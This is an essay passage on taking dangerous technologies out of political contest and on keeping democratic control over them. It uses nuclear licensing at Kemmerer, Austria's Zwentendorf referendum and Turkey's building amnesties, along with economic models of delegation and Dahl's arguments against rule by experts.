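# Depoliticising a dangerous technology and keeping it under democratic control

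## What does it mean to take a technology out of politics?

Depoliticisation means taking a decision out of open political contest by leaving it to experts, tying it to fixed rules or presenting it as necessary, even though it still has political consequences. Governments have done this with interest rates and public borrowing, and also with technologies that could cause a catastrophe, where a mistake would do far more harm. Two nuclear reactors illustrate the difference depoliticisation makes.

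In March 2024 the American company TerraPower applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor near a coal plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US government's expert agency for civilian nuclear safety, issued an environmental statement in October 2025 and a safety evaluation that December. After a mandatory hearing, it authorised the construction permit on 4 March 2026 (NRC, 2026). Building started the next month (*TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, Nuclear News, 2026).

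Austria settled the matter with a referendum on 5 November 1978, when the government asked voters whether to switch on a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, in Lower Austria. They voted no, and the plant never ran. Turnout was 64.1 per cent and the no vote was 50.5 per cent, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, a study of how the country came to reject nuclear energy.

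Neither case is as clear-cut as it looks. Congress and the president have lately been changing how the NRC works, through the ADVANCE Act and a set of executive orders meant to streamline the agency. Bayer attributes the Austrian referendum result mostly to manoeuvring among a small elite of party leaders, and less to the anti-nuclear movement.

### The politics moves somewhere else

Research on depoliticisation began with British economic policy. In 2001, the political scientist Peter Burnham described a style of government that places "at one remove the political character of decision-making". Wamsley (2025) treats this phrase as the field's founding definition in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*. A government passes an unpopular choice to a less visible body, and people direct their anger over the result elsewhere.

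Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, paid more attention to the means of depoliticisation. They used the word for the tools and institutions through which politicians govern indirectly, or persuade the public that it can no longer hold them responsible for an issue. They distinguished three tactics.

The institutional tactic hands decisions to an agency. Most capitalist states did this with monetary policy in the 1990s, when they made their central banks independent, and reactor licensing follows the same pattern. The rule-based tactic ties future decisions to a formula: a cap on government borrowing, say, or a legal ceiling on the radiation dose that a plant may give its neighbours. Preference-shaping works on the audience instead. Politicians persuade people that no real choice exists, as the centrist "Third Way" governments of the 1990s and 2000s did, in Wamsley's account,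 when they presented global financial markets as a constraint that nobody could escape. (With AI the counterparts would be a testing institute, a threshold of computing power and the claim that a race between rivals leaves no alternative.)

Persuasion of this kind can backfire. In 1976 the Austrian government assumed that people opposed nuclear power because they knew too little about it, and it sent experts around the country to present the arguments on both sides. Opponents filled the halls and denounced the experts as spokesmen for the nuclear lobby in front of the national media. Bayer argues that the campaign helped the protest movement grow.

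None of these tactics takes the politics out of a decision. They move it further from elections and public argument, which Flinders and Buller call "arena shifting". Somebody at the NRC still had to judge how much danger the people of a Wyoming town should bear for the sake of electricity. That is a value judgement as well as a technical one, though the value judgement is harder to spot when it is expressed in engineering terms.

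Politicians also don't necessarily give up much control. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, describes how putting contested decisions at one remove can "paradoxically enhance political control". One possible reason is that a minister who writes an agency's mandate and picks its board keeps a good deal of influence over what it does, but no longer has to defend each ruling in public. British politicians, for example, impose fiscal rules on themselves and then often break or adjust them. Several observers whom Wamsley cites conclude that the appeal to discipline matters more than the discipline itself. For a dangerous technology, it therefore seems worth asking who can rewrite the regulator's instructions, as well as who issues permits.

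People outside government can also depoliticise an issue. Wood and Flinders (2014), in *Rethinking depoliticisation*, set out to extend the concept beyond the state, and Policy & Politics' *April 2014 Special Issue* (2014) gives their short definition of it, "the narrowing of the boundaries of democratic politics". A blog post about the article, Wood (2014), in *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, describes three forms. Governmental depoliticisation is delegation to technocrats and arm's-length bodies. Societal depoliticisation happens when the media, interest groups, politicians or celebrities stop discussing an issue, so that it drops out of public debate. Discursive depoliticisation happens when people discuss an issue, even constantly, but consider only one policy or talk as though nothing could be done. Wood does not list companies, but a firm that settles a safety question in its own boardroom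 and never raises it outside depoliticises that question in much the same sense.

Burnham thought this went too far. In *Depoliticisation* (2014), published in the same issue of the journal, Burnham tied the concept to state managers dealing with a crisis and warned that looser uses end in the assertion that "depoliticisation is everywhere". The objection has some merit, since silence about a subject that nobody has yet thought about is hardly a strategy. But a definition that covers only ministers would miss most of what happens to a technology while private firms are developing it. A workable middle course is to ask whether anyone, in government or outside it, has moved a decision or worked to keep it where it was, and not to count silence alone.

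Politicisation is the reverse of depoliticisation: it brings a decision into open political contest. Dür, Hamilton and De Bièvre define it in *Reacting to the politicization of trade policy* as high salience combined with high contestation, meaning that many people care about an issue and disagree about it. Partisan polarisation, in which views divide along party lines, is one possible result of politicisation, but an issue can be politicised without it.

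Politicians blur the two when it suits them. Shortly before the Zwentendorf vote, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, hinted that he would resign if he lost. Afterwards the conservative People's Party accused him of having needlessly "politicised" a factual question. Yet that summer, by Bayer's account, the party had been trying to make nuclear power the main issue of the coming election. *1974–1978*, a page by the House of Austrian History museum (hdgö), describes the party as turning anti-nuclear "overnight".

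### Five things that people run together

Someone who calls a technology "out of politics" may mean that officials keep the decisions about it secret, that experts make those decisions, that the parties agree about it, that the public is not paying attention to it, or that the parties are not fighting over it. These conditions often occur together, which is presumably why people confuse them, but they can also occur separately. The history of Zwentendorf includes most of the combinations.

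Austria first moved into nuclear power with cross-party agreement, little public attention and little secrecy. The two big parties and the business and labour associations jointly chose it in the years after the war, and a public inquiry in 1967 opened the way to a first plant. Scientists pushed for the technology, but party and association leaders made the decision, so this was not rule by experts. In the early 1970s, more than half of people in the region favoured the plant and over 30 per cent did not care either way.

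Protest then emerged while the national parties still agreed on Austria's own nuclear programme and the subject looked closed in parliament. Some time between 1973 and 1975, about 20,000 people demonstrated in the western province of Vorarlberg against a Swiss reactor planned just over the border.

Secrecy does not keep a technology uncontroversial. At the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, secrecy came later, when attention was already high. At the start of 1978, a small communist group uncovered plans to deliver nuclear fuel there secretly, and on 18 January the fuel had to be flown in by helicopter amid heavy protests.

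In December 1978, after the referendum, parliament voted unanimously to ban nuclear power. Deputies from the two main parties had attacked each other bitterly in the debates before the vote, but Bayer, who studied the transcripts, reads the quarrel as posturing over a course both sides had already agreed on. Politicians can also disagree without showing it. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a 2025 article on nuclear weapons and democracy, Sterre van Buuren points out that a candidate who would never carry out a nuclear threat has to sound exactly like one who would, so voters hear no disagreement and the candidates appear to agree.

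That leaves decisions by experts. Kemmerer shows that experts can decide openly, with their reasons on public record. They can also decide during a heated public debate. Wood's example is IVF treatment, where governments may keep their distance from the policy while the public continues to debate what society should allow.

### Emergency as a way out

Presenting an issue as a threat to survival, or securitising it, can also take it out of ordinary politics. In the classic wording, which Gad and Petersen (2012) quote, such a threat is said to require "emergency measures" and justify "actions outside the normal bounds" of politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sorts issues into the non-political, the political and the securitised, and any issue can move between these over time. The idea goes back to Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who treated securitisation as a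 speech act, in which saying the words does something, as with a bet or a promise. The speaker must still persuade an audience, as E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* explains, and presumably the audience can refuse.

An agency's ruling avoids political debate because it looks routine, while a securitised decision avoids it because there seems to be no time to argue. Public attention to a securitised decision may be at its highest just as the public's influence over it declines.

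The danger can still be real. A nuclear attack, for example, would threaten a country's survival. Theorists of securitisation mostly set aside whether a threat is real and study who may act, and which procedures they may skip, once people accept that it is. E-IR suggests asking "Security for whom?", which is worth asking about any technology whose dangers fall on some people more than on others.

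### What citizens would need to keep

How much depoliticisation matters depends on what democratic control requires. Van Buuren, a researcher at Sciences Po in France, defines democracy by its procedures. Citizens must be able to control decisions, whatever they then decide, and Van Buuren names three ways to do so: they can "vote, organize, or participate their way into mattering".

In the representative mode, citizens choose between distinct candidates, know enough to judge them, and can remove them. In the pluralist mode, organisations such as parties and labour unions promote the interests of a group of citizens through official consultation, lobbying or protest. Van Buuren adds that a group's power should be roughly proportional to the share of the population it represents, because money and connections can otherwise crowd out the public. In the participatory mode, citizens take part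 directly, through a referendum or a citizens' assembly, or by withholding their cooperation, for example by dodging a draft. A democracy needs at least one of these modes to give citizens real power over a decision. All three depend on political freedom, political equality and access to information.

By this standard, some ways of taking a technology out of politics are less damaging than they first appear. Van Buuren considers delegation compatible with democracy if officials stay responsive to the public and somebody can hold them to account. Even secrecy can be acceptable if the government states what it keeps secret and why, the information comes out eventually, and something checks abuse. Cross-party agreement, however, can leave voters with nobody to vote for if they disagree. Citizens may well have more control when a reactor is licensed by a regulator that works openly and can be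 removed than when party leaders reach a consensus.

Citizens can consent to a decision beforehand, or they can hold the decision-maker accountable afterwards by requiring an explanation to someone who can impose consequences. Consenting to one step does not mean consenting to the next. As van Buuren notes, a parliament that approves the budget for a nuclear arsenal has not agreed to any particular use of it. At Kemmerer, the company needs a separate licence to operate what it builds. Austria held its referendum after the plant was built, so voters had a say in whether to run it but not in whether to pay for it.

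With most policies, accountability afterwards can make up for limited consent beforehand, because voters can throw out the government and the next one can reverse course. The Austrian decision stayed open to reversal for years while the reactor sat mothballed, and as late as March 1985 the government tried and failed to arrange a second referendum. A catastrophe cannot be reversed, and in the extreme case of nuclear war, van Buuren expects the institutions that would demand an explanation to be destroyed too. Democratic control of such technologies therefore depends heavily on what people can know and decide in advance, which is when decisions tend to pass to experts, rules and emergency powers.

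For any such technology, we need to find out whether moving decisions out of political contest makes a catastrophe less likely. Where it does, we also need to find out whether citizens can keep enough power, before and after a decision, to correct the people who make it.

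## How could less politics mean less risk?

Turkey adopted strong building regulations after the Marmara earthquake of 1999, but its parliament kept passing amnesties for unlicensed and mostly unsafe buildings. In *The Politics of Türkiye's Earthquake*, Ülgen (2023) counts more than twenty amnesties since 1946, including seven in the two decades before the earthquake of February 2023, when more than 40,000 buildings collapsed or became uninhabitable. An amnesty pleases owners and builders immediately, while the harm comes only if there is an earthquake. Ülgen also blames voters, because they could have punished the parties that passed these laws.

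Ülgen describes pandering, in which officials choose what is popular over what they know to be right in order to keep office. This is the simplest reason to think a decision might be safer outside electoral politics. Other arguments concern politicians' short time horizons, the promises they break, the effort it takes to find out what is true, and the dangerous details that an open debate can reveal.

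### The politician, the judge and the referendum

In *The Politician and the Judge*, the economists Maskin and Tirole (2004) model pandering mathematically. In each of two periods, someone must choose between two actions, such as permitting a new reactor design or refusing it. The public gains 1 from a right decision and nothing from a wrong one. Voters do not know which action is right, but they lean towards one, called the popular action, which has probability *p* of being right. On a highly technical question *p* is close to one half, and on a familiar one it is closer to 1.

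Officials do know which action is right, but they may not want to take it. An official shares the public's aims and prefers the right action with probability *π*, which is also at least one half. Otherwise she prefers the wrong one. Voters cannot tell in advance which kind of official they have.

If the public decides by referendum, it picks the popular action in both periods and can expect a payoff of 2*p*. An unelected official serves for both periods and takes the action she prefers, so the public can expect 2*π*. Maskin and Tirole call this official a judge, but most of their analysis applies equally to an appointed regulator.

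An elected official gets a benefit *G*, which Maskin and Tirole call her legacy, from choosing the action she prefers, and a benefit *R* from being in office. If voters re-elect her, she will enjoy both in the second period, discounted by a factor *β* because they lie in the future. The ratio *δ* = *β*(*G* + *R*)/*G* measures how much she values a second term compared with having her way now. Her office-seeking is strong when *δ* is greater than 1.

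Suppose that *δ* is greater than 1, and that voters will not learn before the election whether the first decision was right. Maskin (2010), in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, describes the choice facing an official who prefers the unpopular action. If she takes it, she gains *G* but loses the election. If she takes the popular action, she gains nothing now but *δG* later. She therefore panders, and so does every other official, whatever her aims. Voters have reason to reject anyone who defies them, because the popular action is more likely to be right and an official who avoids it is more likely to have the wrong aims. In the second period she faces no further election, so she does what she prefers. The public can expect *p* from the first decision and *π* from the second.

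That total, *p* + *π*, lies exactly halfway between 2*p* and 2*π*. Under these conditions an elected official is never the best choice, unless *p* and *π* happen to be equal and all three arrangements tie. Two sets of invented numbers show how the ranking can flip:

| Who decides | Expected right decisions out of two | Technical question, reliable officials (*p* = 0.55, *π* = 0.8) | Familiar question, unreliable officials (*p* = 0.9, *π* = 0.6) |
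|---|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 2*p* | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| An elected official | *p* + *π* | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| An unelected official | 2*π* | 1.60 | 1.20 |

Unelected officials do best in the first example and worst in the second. Even when the public is badly placed to judge a question, handing it to experts helps only if they want what the public wants, and expertise does not guarantee that.

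### When one mistake is a catastrophe

Maskin and Tirole's model treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is a poor assumption for a reactor or a virus. The following figures are added to the model for illustration. In this example, the popular action is to permit a technology, and permitting it is right nine times in ten (*p* = 0.9). Wrongly refusing it loses the public 1 unit of benefit, and wrongly permitting it does 100 units of harm. The value of *π* stays at 0.6.

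Voters who permit the technology both times run a one-in-ten risk of losing 100 each time, an expected loss of 20 over the two decisions. An unelected official who shares the public's aims loses nothing. One who does not share them gets every decision wrong and loses 10.9 on average each time, but the chance of having such an official is only 40 per cent, so the expected loss from an unelected official is 8.72 over the two decisions. The elected official, who panders once and then does as she likes, has an expected loss of 14.36. The unelected official therefore does best here, whereas with equal costs she did worst at these values of *p* and *π*.

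This reversal depends on voters considering only which action is more likely to be right. If they also weighed the stakes, they would refuse both times and lose 1.8, far less than under the unelected official. She would do better than such cautious voters only if the probability that she shared the public's aims were about 92 per cent or more. But the cautious voters would go without a technology that would have been fine nine times in ten.

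The risk of catastrophe therefore does not by itself justify taking the decision away from voters. A lot also depends on whether voters neglect rare disasters and how far the public can trust the regulator. Party conflict may distort how voters see a risk. The model's bad official is extreme, since hardly anyone wants a meltdown, but it is easier to imagine an official who serves the industry and permits everything. She would do almost as much damage, with a loss of 10 per decision compared with 10.9 for the model's bad official.

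### Decisions that make a politician's name

Maskin and Tirole also conclude, in politicians' favour, that some decisions are so important that an official cares more about getting her way than about keeping her job. Suppose *G* and *R* are both 1 and *β* is 0.9. Then *δ* is 1.8 and she panders. If the current decision offers a legacy of 3 instead of 1, the ratio falls to 0.6 and she follows her own preference.

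In that case an elected official is better for the public than an unelected one. Both make the same first decision, but voters can remove the elected official if her choice suggests that she does not share their aims. Maskin and Tirole give the example of going to war. They conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions, although a referendum may be even better.

This makes the model awkward to apply to a dangerous technology. Its case for unelected officials is strongest when the public knows little, information is hard to get and results come slowly. All three conditions may hold for a technology that is also as important as a war.

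However, the legacy argument may be weaker for prevention than for war. People can't see an accident that an official prevented, so a politician who wants to be remembered may prefer to open a power station.

### Finding out in time

So far voters have learned nothing before the election, but now suppose that with probability *q* they learn whether the first decision was right. Universal pandering is then possible only if *δ*(1 − 2*q*) is at least 1. If *δq* is greater than 1, officials of both kinds choose the right action in the first period because they expect voters to find out. The public can then expect 1 + *π*, which is more than the 2*π* it can expect from an unelected official, unless *π* is 1. At intermediate values of *q*, officials with the wrong aims do the right thing some of the time, and the public still does better than with an unelected official.

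With *δ* at 1.8, universal pandering can persist only if the chance that voters find out the truth is below about 22 per cent. Above about 56 per cent, every official makes the right first decision. Officials want office just as much in both cases, so the difference comes only from how quickly voters learn the truth.

Voters can learn very little from experience about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a government relaxes a safety rule and raises the yearly chance of a severe accident to one in a thousand. Over a four-year term, voters have a 0.4 per cent chance of seeing the accident. If none happens, they have learned almost nothing about the change, because four years without one were very likely under either rule.

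Voters can judge a politician's decision before an accident happens. Maskin and Tirole point to independent evaluation boards, such as the US General Accounting Office, which publish opinions on how elected officials perform but take no part in their decisions. These boards raise *q*, the probability that voters learn whether a decision was right before the next election. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that such monitors should be unelected, because an elected monitor might also pander. For a dangerous technology, inspections and reports of near misses could serve the same purpose while leaving the decision with politicians.

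### Do voters reward prevention?

Slow results also encourage politicians to think short-term, even when they never have to defy public opinion. The costs of prevention come before the next election, while the benefits may come long after it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

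Rational voters can behave this way too. In Gailmard and Patty's model (*Preventing Prevention*, 2019), politicians know their own motives but voters do not. Fully rational voters in the model are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. One possible explanation is that a voter who sees a large prevention budget cannot easily tell whether the government is careful or corrupt.

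*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about preventing disasters. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent would put prevention before relief and 20 per cent would put relief first. The survey also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In real elections, voters approved 82 per cent of the state legislative referendums on disaster prevention that the paper identified, compared with 75 per cent of state legislative referendums in general.

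These findings can all be true. Survey respondents learn exactly what a governor spent, whereas voters may never hear about a strengthened dam. They do hear about relief, because it follows a disaster that is already in the news. If that explains the gap, publicising preventive work might help as much as moving the decision to experts. The survey covered natural and public health disasters, though, and people may think differently about a technology that also offers them benefits.

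There is some evidence that electoral competition itself can do harm. *Short-Sighted Demands, Long-Term Consequences* (Karagul, 2025) compares neighbourhoods on either side of municipal boundaries after Turkey's 2023 earthquake. Those governed by the same party for more than 25 years suffered about 20 per cent less destruction than politically contested neighbours. Karagul takes this as a reason to share accountability with technical overseers. But the finding concerns parties with safe majorities, not expert agencies, and places that keep one party for a generation may differ in other ways from neighbours just across the boundary.

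### Promises that outlast an election

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when a government does best to announce it and then abandon it once people have responded. People who foresee the reversal will not respond to the announcement. Turkey's building amnesties fit this pattern. According to Ülgen, contractors put up substandard buildings despite the code because they could be certain of getting a licence at election time. Legalising the buildings is popular once families live in them, and each amnesty makes the next illegal block a safer investment.

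An agency may be able to keep commitments more easily than an elected politician. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004), a politician responds to what voters want at the moment, while the law can give an agency a narrow, fixed mission. The paper's main example is a central bank, which can keep inflation down even when letting it rise would briefly help employment. A safety agency with no power to grant amnesties could hold to a building code in much the same way.

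Less politics is only part of the remedy for Turkey. Ülgen also describes corrupt links between contractors and the local bodies meant to inspect them. He criticises the 2017 constitutional change as well, which concentrated power in the presidency in the name of faster decisions and weakened the legislature's check on the president.

An agency's commitment also lasts only as long as its independence. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Her dismissal notice cited only the administration's priorities. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that let Congress protect members of certain agencies from dismissal at will, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential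 firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. An agency that can lose its leaders over a policy disagreement still has its engineers, but companies and citizens have less reason to expect its rules to survive the next election. Presidential appointees also run the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the ruling may affect reactor safety.

### Who bothers to find out?

In Maskin and Tirole's basic model, every official already knows which action is right. In an extension, finding out has a cost *c*. An unelected official will investigate if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *c*, because what she learns changes her decision only when the public's first guess would have been wrong. An elected official needs a stronger reason to investigate, since she can pander using only an opinion poll, and she may learn something that would lose her the election if she acted on it.

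This supports giving technical questions to unelected officials, but such an official has little reason to check the popular view when it is usually right. If *G* is 1, she will give up as much as 0.45 to learn the answer when *p* is 0.55, but only 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. With a dangerous technology, the rare case in which the popular view is wrong may be a catastrophe.

Alesina and Tabellini explain the advantage of experts differently. Their bureaucrat wants to look able to professional peers and future employers, and their politician wants to do just well enough to win. Where ability varies a lot between people, good results are strong evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat works harder to produce them. The politician works less hard, because re-election now depends more on whether she turns out to have the talent. Bureaucrats therefore do better at technical tasks even if they are no more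 gifted than politicians. Alesina and Tabellini's full list of conditions is longer:

| Condition | Favours an agency | Favours politicians |
|---|---|---|
| What good results depend on | Technical ability | Effort |
| The public's goals | Stable and well known | Uncertain or changing |
| Temptation to break promises or favour the short term | Strong | Weak |
| Organised interests | Large stakes, and courts that punish bribery | Small stakes, or widespread corruption |
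| Losers to compensate, or policies to combine | Few | Many |

Reactor licensing meets several of the conditions for giving a decision to an agency instead of politicians. It is technical, it needs rules that last, and the companies have a lot at stake. But people's goals for a new technology may change as they learn what it can do, and a town that accepts a reactor may want something in return, which politicians are better able to arrange.

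Alesina and Tabellini suggest dividing such work so that politicians set an agency's goal and the agency chooses how to meet it. The British government does this when it gives the Bank of England an inflation target. For a dangerous technology, parliament could set the acceptable risk, meaning the danger society agrees to bear for the benefit, and an agency could decide whether a particular design stays within it. In Maskin and Tirole's model, unelected officials also get less discretion than elected ones, because voters can learn from an elected official's choices and act on what they learn.

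### What open debate can give away

A good public argument needs detail, and some details are dangerous. If a legislator asks how someone might defeat a safeguard and gets a full answer on the record, that answer is also available to anyone who wants to defeat it. An opposition party that wants to prove the government careless has a reason to describe a danger vividly. The problem is worst when knowledge is the main thing an attacker lacks, as with a method for making a virus more transmissible. It is smaller for a reactor, because a parliamentary transcript isn't enough to build one.

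Maskin and Tirole's model does not include this risk. In the model, voters learn only whether a decision was right, and learning that tends to help. The argument therefore justifies a limited kind of secrecy. People can know who approved an experiment, why, and what risk it poses to them without seeing the laboratory protocol. Hiding the decision as well would lower *q* and give elected officials less reason to choose well.

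### Handing over the blame

Politicians may want experts in charge for reasons that have little to do with safety. In a companion paper, *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) ask which tasks an ambitious politician would give away. She keeps those that let her hand out benefits to a winning coalition or raise campaign money, and tends to give away risky ones. Risk-averse voters punish bad luck more harshly than they reward good luck, so she benefits if an agency is in charge when something goes wrong.

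A politician's preference for safe tasks has limits. If she keeps only a safe task, voters can see clearly how well she does it, so she has to work harder. If the task is risky, they may put a poor result down to bad luck. Alesina and Tabellini therefore describe a trade-off between winning votes and working less. They also note that a scapegoat can benefit the public. European governments sometimes blame the European Commission for constraints they privately welcome, which lets them carry out necessary but unpopular policies.

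It follows that the existence of an expert agency is weak evidence that delegation has reduced a danger. A technology that could cause a disaster is the kind of task a politician would like someone else to answer for, whether or not the agency can manage it. (Many people also have a moral objection to letting experts settle how much risk others should bear.)

### When a company owns the technology

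Maskin and Tirole's official knows which action is right and has the power to take it. When private firms own the technology, an official may lack that knowledge or that power. A company usually knows most about its own product, and the regulator learns what the company discloses or what the law allows inspectors to examine. The company may also act before the regulator can. Unless a law prevents it, an AI developer can use a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, internally before any official has looked at it.

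If no permit is needed, keeping politicians out leaves the decision with the company's managers. They then take the unelected official's place in the model, and *π* becomes the chance that their interests match the public's. Maskin and Tirole assume that *π* is at least one half and that it depends on the pool of candidates and the public's ability to screen them, but the public does not screen managers. A firm that would collect most of the profit from a launch but pay for only part of a disaster has a reason to take more risk than the public would accept. The threat of lawsuits and damage to its reputation gives it some reason to be careful, but a firm cannot pay out more than it owns.

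Managers also lack the main advantage that unelected officials have in the model, which is the freedom to do the right thing when it is unpopular. Maskin and Tirole mention research in corporate finance suggesting that the threat of takeover or replacement pushes managers towards investments that pay off quickly. A company racing a rival may pander to investors and customers much as a politician panders to voters.

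Putting an agency in charge of the companies solves part of the problem. In Alesina and Tabellini's 2004 model, an industry can legally influence politicians through campaign money but can influence an agency only through bribes, so an agency is harder to capture where the courts are strong. They concede in a footnote that companies can also influence technical experts by offering them well-paid jobs after public service. This exception is serious for a new technology, because the bureaucrat in their model works hard to impress future employers. If nearly all of those employers are the firms she regulates, the same ambition may make her lenient.

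Politicians may even be most willing to delegate regulation of the industries that are hardest to control. Alesina and Tabellini (2005) predict that politicians will delegate the regulation of a single industry more often than trade policy, where competing industries bid for favours. The firms in a single industry all want the same thing, which gives them a strong bargaining position and leaves politicians little to gain from regulating them directly. Maskin and Tirole also assume that nobody can evade the constitution's rules on who decides, but a company may be able to move its work to another country.

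A licensing law restores some of the missing conditions. TerraPower needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to build its reactor at Kemmerer, so it first had to submit evidence about the design. The commissioners could then make an informed choice, although under the model it would still matter whether they want what the public wants, and who can replace them if they do not.

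## What does depoliticising hide, and who loses a say?

In Maskin and Tirole's model, the right decision benefits everyone equally, and the difficulty is finding someone who knows what it is and will make it. Decisions about a dangerous technology rarely affect everyone equally, because the people who profit from it may not be the people it could kill. A regulator who approves it is choosing between their interests, even if the approval looks like a calculation.

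### Two plans with the same death toll

Suppose a regulator in a country of about 10 million people will allow any technology that kills no more than ten people a year on average. Two companies apply. All the figures are invented.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Who could die | Any of 10 million users | Any of 50,000 residents of one town |
| Who benefits | The same users | Everyone except the town |
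| How people die | About ten separate accidents a year | A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly risk to each exposed person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies in 30 years | Practically none | About 97 per cent |
| Deaths in a very bad year | Perhaps 20 | 10,000 |

Both plans meet the limit, but a resident of the town under plan B runs 200 times the risk of a user under plan A and gets nothing in return. A regulator who wants the best chance of no deaths should choose plan B, while one who most wants to avoid a disaster should choose plan A.

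Engineers noticed this problem early in the history of nuclear power. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recount the work of Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr distinguished individual from societal risk. In current usage, individual risk is one person's yearly chance of being killed, and societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people at once. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, a level of risk he believed people accept in everyday life.

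Plan A easily meets Starr's limit, and plan B breaks it. But if the regulator averages plan B's expected deaths over the whole country, the risk falls to about one in a million and plan B passes too. The regulator can't determine by measurement which population to divide by. Starr thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk, and that putting technical experts in charge of the decision was a sign of autocracy.

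The physicist Adrian Kent made a related complaint about studies of whether physics experiments could cause a global catastrophe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he objected that the people running the facilities chose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists then applied their own criteria for acceptable risk, which might not match the views of the public or of risk specialists.

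### Dahl's case against guardians

The American political scientist Robert Dahl used the name guardianship for rule by a qualified minority instead of by the people. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, argued against it using the example that seems to favour it most. Few policies are as complex as nuclear strategy, and none could kill as many people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

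1. Deciding how much danger to accept takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge.
2. Technical knowledge does not make anyone a better moral judge.
3. Nobody can rely on rulers who are free of all control to serve other people's interests.
4. A society should therefore not hand experts the final authority over such decisions.

To support the first step, Dahl lists moral questions that nuclear planners cannot avoid, including whether a country may risk a war in order to deter one, which targets it may hit, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. He also imagines two strategies. One offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, nearly everyone in the United States would die. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population. Dahl says there can be no expert answer to such a choice, and the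 same is true of plans A and B.

On the second step, he argues that specialists know one subject well and must neglect others, and that working on weapons may dull their moral sense. No discipline combines moral and technical understanding. Anyone who claims that theirs does could test the claim by proposing policies in a dozen fields and having specialists in each field assess them.

Dahl also doubts that experts handle uncertainty much better than other people. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that will kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the first. When the experimenters reword the options in a logically equivalent way, most choose the second, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

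The third step rests on claims by two older writers. Lord Acton said that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. John Stuart Mill said that people's interests are safe only when they can defend those interests themselves and are in the habit of doing so.

Dahl's argument is against guardianship, under which people give up authority that they can recover only through revolution. When people delegate authority, they can take it back, so the argument gives no reason to abolish the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose powers Congress can change. It counts for more when a decision is hard to undo, or when the public does not know that anyone has made it.

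One of Dahl's supporting arguments works badly for catastrophes, though. He says that people who govern themselves learn from their mistakes, but they can't learn if the first mistake kills them.

### Could other experts do the checking?

Shaveko (2024), in *Демократия и содержательная справедливость* (Democracy and Substantive Justice), criticises the version of this argument in Dahl's later book *Democracy and Its Critics*. Shaveko, a legal scholar at the Russian Academy of Sciences, first argues that anyone who defends democracy as a good way to find just policies has to assume that justice exists and that people can know something about it. But then some people probably know more about justice than others, as in any other subject, and moral philosophers are the most likely candidates.

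This would damage a claim that moral expertise is impossible, but the 1985 argument depends only on the weaker claim that people who understand reactors or missiles are no better than others at deciding who should bear the danger. Shaveko gives no reason to think that they are better. Shaveko also wants philosophers mostly to help citizens see what their own principles imply, not to impose views on them.

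A stronger objection is that even if power corrupts, the people need not be the ones to control it. Separate parts of an elite could check each other, as courts and ministries already do. Shaveko admits that these parts might conspire, but thinks that widening political rights risks incompetent rule.

Acton's saying does leave this gap, because it shows only that somebody has to check the rulers. Mill's, which Shaveko does not discuss, partly fills it. Under plan B, a company, a ministry and a court might watch each other closely and still approve the disaster risk if everyone who works for them lives outside the town. Mutual checking is good at catching bribery but less reliable at protecting people whom all the checkers can ignore without consequence.

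Majority rule can ignore those people too. In an example Shaveko borrows, everyone else in a building votes to make one ground-floor resident pay to repair the lift. In a national referendum, 10 million people who benefit from plan B could outvote the 50,000 who might die. By Dahl's argument, the town should have a vote, but by Mill's, its residents also need a way to defend themselves, such as legal rights or a local veto.

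Shaveko's last objection concerns how to identify the right experts. Physicists can certify other physicists, and doctors can be licensed without a public vote, because their professions have tests of competence that members broadly accept. No comparable test shows who is competent to decide how many deaths a cheaper power supply is worth. Shaveko also expects political fights over who counts as a professional once professionals hold political power, which suggests that the conflict would continue in another form.

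A modest version of Dahl's conclusion still holds. Popular control is one check among several and can itself be unjust, but without it, some people depend on the goodwill of others.

### Conflict that comes back

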